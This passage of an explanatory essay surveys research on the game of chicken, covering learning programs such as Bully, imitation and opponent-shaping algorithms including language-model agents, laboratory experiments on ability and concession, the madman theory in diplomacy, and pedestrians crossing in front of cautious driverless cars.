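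Bully's opponents used Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards. The learner keeps an estimate of what each move is worth. After each round, it shifts the estimate for the move it just made a tenth of the way towards the result. It usually makes the move with the higher estimate, but one time in ten it picks at random, in case the other move has become better.

This example leaves out the random moves and Q-learning's allowance for future rewards. Suppose the learner meets Bully after playing an opponent that always swerved, so its estimated values are 3.5 for going straight and 3 for swerving.

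| Round | Estimate for going straight | Estimate for swerving | Learner's move | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.00 | straight | 1 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 3.00 | straight | 1 |
| 3 | 3.03 | 3.00 | straight | 1 |
| 4 | 2.82 | 3.00 | swerve | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 2.85 | swerve | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.82 | 2.72 | straight | 1 |
| 7 | 2.64 | 2.72 | swerve | 1.5 |

The learner first swerves after three crashes. It still goes straight now and then because both estimates are too high. With more experience, the estimate for going straight falls towards 1 and the estimate for swerving falls towards 1.5. After 16 crashes, the estimate for going straight is below 1.5, and the learner swerves from then on. It has no representation of Bully's unresponsiveness, or even of having an opponent.

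Littman and Stone ran each match for 30,000 rounds and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000. They repeated this 100 times with two kinds of learner, one with no memory of earlier moves and one that remembered its own last move. The table gives the average payoff of the program named on the left.

| | Against the learner with no memory | Against the learner that remembers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bully** | 3.375 | 3.374 |
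| **Godfather** | 2.849 | 2.948 |
| **A learner of the same kind** | 2.452 | 2.868 |

Bully did best against both learners. Its score is what one would expect if the learner always swerved except when it experimented with a random move. Half of those random moves are swerves, so the learner swerves 95% of the time, and Bully's expected score is 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. The same calculation gives the learner about 1.475, less than half as much.

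Littman and Stone concluded that chicken gives players "an incentive to act stupid". In their slides for the same work, *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, they put this more bluntly as "Feign stupidity!" If two programs can both learn, learning becomes a game of chicken too, because each gains by putting it off until the other has learned to swerve.

### What Bully needs from its opponent

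Bully's opponent learns to swerve only by crashing into it. With the payoffs of the standard example, the same simplified learner would need only two crashes before it swerved for good, because those payoffs make each crash much worse. Unlike a program, a driver may not survive the first crash to play another round.

Bully also needs an opponent that adapts. Two Bullies crash in every round and get 1 each. Godfather, the other fixed program in the table, starts by swerving and continues as long as its opponent swerved in the previous round. Otherwise it goes straight, which limits the opponent to 1.5 at most. Two Godfathers therefore keep swerving and get 3 each. Littman and Stone didn't report a match between Bully and Godfather, but the two rules imply that they would crash in every round after the first.

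Godfather's threat works best on an opponent that can connect its own last move with what happens next. Littman and Stone found the clearest example in the prisoner's dilemma, where Godfather averaged 2.95 against the learner with memory and only 1.38 against the one without. The learner without memory resembles Schelling's adversary who is too unintelligent to understand a threat, but here its immunity to threats prevented a deal that would have benefited both sides. Bully did no better in that game, averaging about 1.2 against either learner. It scored much higher in chicken, where the learners' best response to its stubbornness was to swerve.

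### Copying the more successful player

Some simple programs do respond to the opponent and are still hard to beat. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies a rule called "imitate-the-best". If the opponent got the higher payoff in a round, the imitator copies the opponent's move in the next round. Otherwise it repeats its own move. The idea for the study came from an experiment in which people easily beat every program they faced except this one.

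Duersch and colleagues tested the imitator against the toughest opponent they could define. She knows the imitator's rule and first move, never makes a mistake, is infinitely patient, and cares only about how far ahead of the imitator she finishes. They call imitation "essentially unbeatable" in a game if her total lead, even over infinitely many rounds, can't exceed the largest lead possible in a single round.

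Chicken is one of these games. With the standard payoffs, a match runs as follows.

1. The imitator starts by swerving. If the opponent swerves too, they both get 0 and nothing changes.
2. If she goes straight, she gets +1 and the imitator gets −1, so she leads by 2.
3. The imitator copies her and goes straight in the next round.
4. If she also goes straight, both get −10 and the lead stays at 2. If she swerves, the imitator gains 2 on her.
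5. Either way, she hasn't outscored the imitator in that round, so it goes straight again, and it does so forever.

An opponent can therefore take advantage of the imitator once, after which it behaves like a rock. An opponent who wants a high score, and doesn't care about being ahead, would do better never to provoke it. She can get 0 a round by always swerving, but if she goes straight once, she gets +1 and then at best −1 in every later round.

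In rock–paper–scissors, the same opponent can win every round. If the imitator plays rock, she plays paper. It then copies her paper, so she plays scissors, and when it copies scissors, she plays rock. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, her lead grows by 2 a round without limit. Duersch and colleagues call this a money pump.

They proved that, in symmetric games with a finite number of moves, an opponent can do this only if the game contains a set of moves like rock, paper and scissors. For every move in the set, another must outscore it. Chicken has no such set because it has only two moves, and since going straight outscores swerving, swerving can't also outscore going straight. The same reasoning covers every symmetric game with two moves. The version published in 2012 keeps the money-pump result but calls the rule "imitate-if-better". *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022)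 extends the analysis to games with more players and finds that imitation can be beaten in some of them.

The theorem limits the difference between the two scores, but it doesn't guarantee that either score is good. That distinction matters a great deal in chicken. Suppose three programs each play 100 rounds, with the standard payoffs, against a car with a rock on the accelerator.

| Program | Its total | The rock's total | The rock's lead |
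|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | −100 | +100 | 200 |
| Imitator that starts by swerving | −991 | −989 | 2 |
| Always goes straight | −1000 | −1000 | 0 |

The program that loses to the rock by the most points has by far the best score. The imitator stays within 2 points of the rock by crashing 99 times. Two imitators also crash in every round after the first if one starts by going straight and the other by swerving, because the second copies the first.

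So "unbeatable" is the right word for a tournament in which only rank counts, but it doesn't describe well what a driver wants. The theorem does show that a very clever opponent can't keep exploiting this simple rule in chicken. Duersch and colleagues also cite a case in which imitators come out well ahead. Schipper found in a 2009 paper that when some firms in a market imitate and others choose the best reply to the previous period, the imitators earn more in the long run. Producing a lot in such a market is similar to going straight, because the other firms' best reply is to produce less.

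### Programs that anticipate the opponent's learning

Bully was designed to play against an opponent that learns. Later programs work out how the opponent is learning and try to steer that learning, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) tested two such methods on chicken. In its version of the game, both players get 30 if they swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one goes straight, that player gets 40 and the other gets 0.

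After each round, an ordinary learner in this study adjusts its strategy slightly in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the opponent's strategy stayed the same. The first method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), also calculates how the opponent is about to change its strategy and how the learner's own adjustment will affect that change. The second method, SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), does the same but limits how hard the learner tries to influence the opponent.

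Hutter's programs could also predict each other's moves. Each program's strategy specified how often to base its move on a prediction, how to respond to each predicted move, and what to do the rest of the time. To stop the programs from predicting each other's predictions without end, he made each one move without a prediction at least one time in a thousand.

When two ordinary learners met, one ended up always going straight and the other always swerving, for an average payoff of 20. Small differences in their random starting points determined which one went straight. With LOLA, the outcome depended on each program's look-ahead setting. At a setting of 1, a program assumed that its opponent would change as much in one step as the opponent really did, and higher settings assumed a larger change. The table gives the average payoff of the program on the left after 1,000 steps.

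| Look-ahead | against 1 | against 3 | against 10 | against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A program that looked 3 ahead usually pushed one that looked 1 ahead into swerving, but programs that looked 10 or 30 ahead got almost nothing against either of them. According to Hutter, a learner set to look far ahead relies too much on the opponent continuing in its current direction. A higher setting therefore doesn't necessarily mean better foresight. It would be a stretch to call this a victory for the less intelligent program, because the programs with high settings are more like a driver who swerves out of bad judgement.

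With SOS, a program that looked 3 steps ahead beat one that looked 1 step ahead so thoroughly that the loser averaged a score of 0. The winner could still predict its opponent, but Hutter found that it had gradually learned not to base its moves on those predictions and had stopped swerving. He compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

This weakens the claim that a lack of intelligence wins at chicken. Bully was simpler than the learners it beat, while Hutter's winner looked further ahead than its opponent, and both won by going straight whatever the other did. A less able player may be unable to respond to its opponent, but an abler one can learn not to respond when that helps it win. The abler program can also play differently in other games. When Hutter's programs played a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each player 30, pairs that looked 3 ahead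 mostly cooperated and averaged nearly 30 each. A program that could only defect would have got about 10.

### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and played matches of 20 rounds. The prompt described the game and gave both players' last moves, and the model answered with a single letter, S for swerve or G for go straight.

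The ordinary learner adjusted itself after every match to raise its own payoff. The other copy, the shaper, adjusted itself only after five matches in a row, to raise its total payoff across them, so it could learn from how its opponent changed between matches. The shaper's prompt also included a count of how often each combination of moves had occurred.

| | First player gets | Second player gets |
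|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shaper against an ordinary learner | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The averages in the first row are equal, but the results within each run were not, because one learner ended up going straight and the other swerving. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it swerved, and the opponent adapted, so the shaper ended up being the one going straight. This worked almost equally well whether the opponent initially swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

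The shaper won even though both players had the same underlying model. It had a longer horizon and more information, and it changed less often. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested the information separately and found that a summary of past moves wasn't enough to produce the effect. It's still unclear how much of the advantage came from planning and how much from adapting more slowly. Littman and Stone's advice to put off learning suggests that a crude program might gain something just by adapting slowly. The experiment used only one small model, and the players couldn't talk to each other.

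### When both programs try it

Two programs that each try to make the other swerve can do worse than two ordinary learners. In Hutter's experiments with a simplified version of the LOLA or SOS formulas and a high look-ahead, both programs went straight and got −30, the worst possible result, because each predicted that the other was about to start swerving. The full formulas avoided this, and two LOLA programs most often both swerved at some intermediate settings. But two programs with a look-ahead of 3 still averaged only about 21, close to the 20 that ordinary learners got.

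*The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) calls this failure "The Chicken Catastrophe" and traces it to the reasoning behind Bully. Many shaping methods approximate the move that is best when the opponent chooses a best response to it. In chicken that move is to go straight, which is a bad move if the opponent reasons the same way. The paper adds that a malicious opponent could ruin such a program's results just by running the same program. It proposes a broader family of strategies that can reach an equilibrium against copies of themselves.

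It is unclear whether more capable language models are better at avoiding this outcome. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had 13 models play several games, including chicken, against copies of themselves. On its scale, 0 is the equilibrium payoff, 1 is the best possible result and −1 is the worst. Most models scored near 0 in chicken. The commercially hosted models scored well above 0, which suggests that ability may help. But among the models the researchers ran themselves, size didn't predict the score. Gemma 3 12B got 0.76 and the slightly larger DeepSeek-R1 14B got 0.53.

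## Experiments with people and records of real conflicts

A direct test of the claim would take an ability away from randomly chosen players, for instance by cutting their time to react, and have them play chicken against opponents who know about the handicap. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest ones use related games in which people learn how able their opponent is or decide how much to see.

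### When players know who scored higher

In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different concerts. Each can insist on their own choice or concede. These are the payoffs from one experiment, with player A's first.

| | B insists | B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 48, 25 |
| **A concedes** | 25, 48 | 0, 0 |

As in chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and there are two equilibria in which one does. But if both players concede, they get nothing, whereas two drivers who both swerve get the second-best outcome. Insisting is also much less dangerous than going straight, because it has the higher expected payoff unless the other player is more than 66% likely to insist. The equivalent threshold for going straight in the standard example of chicken is 10%.

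In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2023), Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues had 330 people play this game in laboratories in Heidelberg and Frankfurt. The participants first took a 36-question test of abstract reasoning, then played 26 matches, each with a randomly chosen partner. After each round, the match had a 75% chance of continuing. In some sessions but not others, the screen showed players their own test score and roughly what their partner had scored.

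Low scorers did not benefit when their partners knew their scores. The higher scorer in a pair insisted about 6 percentage points more often than in the sessions without scores, and the lower scorer got their preferred outcome about 6 points less often. The higher scorers gained nothing overall, because coordination also failed more often. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the higher scorers probably insisted more because they expected a less able partner to give in. A rock benefits because the optimiser knows it won't give way, but these players seem to have taken a low score as a sign that their partner would.

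In a second version, players who conceded received 12 instead of 25. This time, lower scorers got their preferred outcome about 5 percentage points more often when players knew the scores. Higher scorers insisted no more than in the sessions without scores, and may have insisted slightly less. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that lower scorers were less willing to accept such a small share, and that this discouraged higher scorers from insisting. In both versions, knowing the scores made less difference in the second half of the sessions, when players had more experience of how others behaved.

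Another 100 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When players could see the scores, the higher scorer in a pair cooperated on the first move about 12 percentage points less often. In Wei Dai's "Smart Losers", ordinary players shun smart ones, but in this experiment the more able players were more distrustful.

Less able players had a clearer advantage in a one-shot experiment. In *Coordination and Sophistication*, Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022) tested the reasoning of 183 people in Barcelona and told the top group they were "High" and the bottom group they were "Low". The 106 High and 43 Low players then played the battle of the sexes against both kinds of opponent, without learning the results. The player who got their way received 51 or 70, and the one who conceded received 50. The table shows how often players insisted.

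| Player | Received for getting their way | Against a High opponent | Against a Low opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 51 | 54% | 35% |
| High | 70 | 68% | 37% |
| Low | 51 | 63% | 53% |
| Low | 70 | 60% | 60% |

High players gave way much more often to Low players than to each other. Low players behaved about the same against both, and the differences in their rows are not statistically significant. For the version with 70, these percentages imply that the Low player got their way in 38% of encounters between a High and a Low player, and the High player in 15%.

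In that version, High players were right to concede to Low players, because conceding earned them 30 on average and insisting earned 28. Overall, when the two types met, Low players averaged 34 and High players about 29. High players still did better against Low players than against each other, where they averaged 26 because both often insisted.

Alaoui and colleagues explain this with a model in which people keep thinking while it seems worth the effort. A player inclined to concede might gain 70 by changing her mind, but one inclined to insist might gain only 50, so players are more likely to stop thinking when they are inclined to insist. A High player assumes that a Low opponent stopped early, at "insist", and responds by conceding. This can happen even if the Low player isn't stubborn, as long as both players agree, rightly or wrongly, on who reasons further.

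Another game in the same experiment counts against seeing the Low player as having moved first. If both players insisted, they got 130 each, the worst outcome for both, so in this respect the game was closer to chicken. If both conceded, they got 170 each. If only one insisted, that player got 230 and the other got 190 or 220, depending on the version. High players now insisted more against Low players than against each other, by 35% to 19% in the 190 version. In the 220 version, the difference was only 25% to 23% and was not significant.

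The model correctly predicts the direction of this reversal in the second version but makes no prediction for the first, the only version with a clear difference. In the first version, Low players still did slightly better in mixed pairs, averaging about 185 to the High players' 181. This was because they insisted more often than High players, not because High players gave way to them.

These two studies varied what people knew about each other's ability, which makes sense if the advantage depends on the opponent's beliefs, but their results differ. In the battle of the sexes, Low players in Barcelona got their way more often than High players in both versions, but lower scorers in Germany lost out when conceding paid 25. Repeated play may account for some of the difference, since a player who expects to meet the same partner again has a reason to insist now to try to teach the partner to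 concede. Lambrecht and colleagues cite the Barcelona study as evidence that larger inequality favours the less able player, but its figures don't show this clearly. The share of mixed pairs that settled on the Low player's preferred outcome was 41% in the version with 51 and 38% in the version with 70.

### Choosing not to look

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, let people choose to handicap themselves. Their game resembles the number game. Two players, A and B, each demand a share of 100 points, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than 100. A chooses first. If B can see A's demand, B is in the predictor's position, and a purely self-interested B would accept whatever A left over. But B can decide not to look before A chooses, which is a milder form of Kahn's dark glasses.

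In the experiment, 254 people in Copenhagen played 15 rounds with changing opponents. In one treatment, A knew whether B would look. In another, B made the same choice, but A had to make a demand without knowing what B had chosen. The table shows B's average points.

| | B looks | B doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| **A knows which** | 31 | 46 |
| **A doesn't know** | 34 | 21 |

The handicap helped only when the opponent knew about it, as Schelling had argued. When A knew that B wouldn't look, A asked for exactly half in 90% of cases, and B usually did too. When A didn't know, A asked for 60 on average. A B player who hadn't looked typically asked for about 49, and the two demands often came to more than 100.

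The B players chose whether to look, so those who looked may have differed from the others in other ways. A third treatment, in which B always saw A's demand, allows a fairer comparison. B players averaged 35 points there, compared with about 42 for all B players who could openly choose whether to look. The groups differed only in whether B had that choice, so having it probably raised B's average by about 7 points.

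In chicken, the unresponsive driver gains at the opponent's expense, but here A lost only about 3 points. A averaged 46 when A knew whether B looked, regardless of which B did, compared with 49 in the third treatment. When B looked, A demanded more but often got nothing, because B players turned down greedy demands even though this left them with nothing too. For example, when A demanded 80, 70% of the B players in the third treatment asked for more than the remaining 20. B avoided these standoffs by not looking. People who always accept what they are offered would have gained more from the handicap, because looking would have left them with almost nothing.

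At first, most B players didn't see the advantage of not looking. When A would know whether B had looked, the share of B players who chose not to look rose from under 40% in the first round to over 85% by the end. When A wouldn't know, most B players sensibly looked from the start. Poulsen and Roos found that players were more likely to avoid looking if doing so had paid well in earlier rounds. This need for practice is a problem for anybody who hopes to use a deliberate handicap in a real game of chicken. These players had 15 rounds to learn, and the worst they could do in any round was earn nothing.

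### Trusting an imperfect view

Bagwell argued that a first mover loses his advantage if the opponent's view of his move is even slightly unreliable. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested this on 142 people in Berlin, using a game very similar to Bagwell's. The leader chose a large or a moderate output, and the follower then chose a small or a moderate one. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

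| | Follower chooses small | Follower chooses moderate |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses large** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader chooses moderate** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower saw only the outside before choosing. The chance that it showed the false choice was 0%, 1% or 10%.

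With a 1% error rate, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the large output in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, the number rose from 7 to 14. In an extra session with 10% errors and ten rounds, it rose from 3 of the 11 leaders to 9. The two who still avoided the large output at the end said they found it too risky. Bagwell's argument fits the first-round results with 10% errors fairly well, but fails once people have some experience.

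The followers believed the envelope. When it showed a large output, they chose the moderate output only 16 times out of 212, although in Bagwell's equilibrium they always would. Even if the envelope is wrong 10% of the time, a leader whose follower believes it can expect 4.48 marks from the large output and 3.52 from the moderate one. In the standard example of chicken, a driver also does better by going straight if his opponent trusts an equally unreliable view of his move, but he averages only −0.1 because one encounter in ten ends in a crash.

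Some followers also refused to give way when they saw the leader's choice without error. They answered the large output with the moderate one about 10% of the time, which reduced their own payoff from 2.40 to 0.80 marks. If drivers did this as often, the payoff from going straight in full view would average about −0.14. Drivers would probably act on spite less often, since a collision is much worse than losing 1.60 marks, but the experiment can't show how much less often.

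### How people settle into roles

People can also exploit an opponent who adapts. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2010), Duersch, Kolb, Oechssler and Schipper had people compete against learning programs in a market where a firm does best to produce less when its rival produces more. Many participants kept their output high until the program cut its own, much as Bully does in chicken. They could exploit every type of program except the imitator. Since the people were hardly less intelligent than the programs, this is evidence that persistence helps, but not that low ability does.

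Persistence also matters when people play each other. *Learning and Sophistication* (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) describes an earlier experiment with fixed pairs in which the more tenacious players led and the pairs coordinated around them.

Roles can emerge even when the players don't differ. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran eight sessions of hawk–dove in California, with 10 or 12 people in each. Players could switch between hawk and dove at any time during a two-minute period and earned money continuously. Two hawks got 0 each, two doves got 9 each, and when a hawk faced a dove, the hawk got 15 and the dove got 3.

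In half of the periods, each person played against everyone else in the session. Play settled close to the mixed equilibrium, in which two-thirds of the choices are hawk and everyone averages 5. In the other half, the software split the players into two groups, and each person played only against the other group. Play then moved towards an equilibrium in which one group is all hawks and the other all doves, although nobody had told the players which arrangement they were playing under.

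The computer had assigned everyone's first move at random, and these moves helped predict which group became the hawks. So a group could earn 3 instead of 15 because of small chance differences at the start. In a real conflict, an observer who saw only the result might credit the winners with toughness or blame the losers for being too clever.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

The madman theory is the idea that a leader can gain from seeming mad. Richard Nixon reportedly told an aide that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that the Soviet Union would notice and press North Vietnam to compromise. North Vietnam did not compromise. It is hard to tell whether Soviet leaders missed the signal, disbelieved it, or believed it and did nothing, and each possibility would mean something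 different for the theory.

"Mad" can describe a leader who has extreme aims, is unpredictable or has poor judgement. The distinction matters because a threat works only if giving way makes conflict less likely. In chicken, swerving always prevents the crash, but a government that gives way to a foreign leader may be attacked anyway.

Suppose a government values giving way at −1 if it keeps the peace, and a conflict at −10. The chances of conflict in this table are invented.

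| The other leader | Chance of conflict if refused | Chance of conflict if the government gives way | Refusing pays | Giving way pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has one extreme aim, and stops once he achieves it | 90% | 0% | −9 | −1 |
| Acts at random | 50% | 50% | −5 | −5.5 |
| Judges badly, and sometimes fails to notice a concession | 50% | 30% | −5 | −3.7 |

The government should concede to the first leader but not to the second, although both are dangerous. Conceding to the third is worthwhile only because he usually notices. In general, the government should concede only if the chance of conflict after a refusal is above 0.1 + 0.9b, where b is the chance of conflict after a concession. When b is 0, this is the 10% rule.

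McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, similarly separates leaders who seem to calculate rationally in pursuit of extreme aims from those who don't seem to weigh consequences. She also distinguishes madness that seems limited to one issue from madness that seems part of the leader's whole character. She argues that extreme aims on a single issue help most in coercion, while a leader who seems extreme about everything has trouble convincing others that a concession will satisfy him. She illustrates the argument with Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi, but four cases can't establish how often it holds.

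In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), McManus tested the theory on a much larger set of leaders, measuring their reputations for madness from news reports. She found that such a reputation made it harder for leaders to deter challenges in general. In crises, it helped or hurt depending on the circumstances. This measure reflects what journalists wrote, which may not match what rival governments believed. Journalists may also be quicker to call a leader mad once he is in a conflict, which would make such a reputation look more harmful than it is.

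Survey experiments avoid this second problem because the researcher decides at random which respondents read about a mad leader. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five such experiments and found that perceived madness gave a leader a limited advantage against foreign opponents but significantly reduced his support at home. That loss of support could weaken his threat if the opponent expects his own country to restrain him. Kahn had similar doubts about whether a democracy could use the method. But survey respondents have nothing at stake in an imaginary crisis, and they may not react as a government would.

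None of this research directly tests whether less able leaders do better. A leader's reputation for madness may come from extreme aims, theatrical behaviour or poor judgement, and a highly able leader can have extreme aims or behave theatrically.

### Pedestrians and cautious cars

Road crossings are a more literal version of chicken. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) used game theory to analyse encounters between pedestrians and driverless cars designed to avoid risk. Most pedestrians hesitate to step out in front of a human driver, who may be distracted, drunk or aggressive. If they know that a driverless car will stop, they can cross whenever they like. Millard-Ball concluded that this could make cities more pleasant for pedestrians but slow driverless cars so much that fewer people would want to use them.

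Reliability is a disadvantage here because a pedestrian can cross in front of a car that is almost certain to stop. Suppose that crossing at once is worth +1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and being hit is worth −1000. The pedestrian should cross if the chance that the car won't stop is below about 1 in 1,000. A pedestrian who knows the failure rates should therefore cross in front of a self-driving car that fails to stop one time in 100,000, but give way to a human driver who fails one time in 100.

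This is the clearest everyday example of the claim, but the pedestrian who takes advantage of the car reasons correctly about how it will respond, like the human in the number game, so he is not the less able player. The careless human driver does benefit from a lack of ability, but over many crossings he also hits more people.

Millard-Ball's article presents a model, not observations of pedestrians. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo's driverless taxis had begun to drive more assertively in San Francisco, which is some evidence that operators have seen a need for less timid cars. A car can be more assertive when it merges or pulls away from a junction, where the other party is usually a driver who wants to avoid a dent. Being more assertive with pedestrians is much harder. No operator could credibly threaten to run people over, and a car that looked as if it might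 not stop would lose its advantage once people learned that it always stopped.
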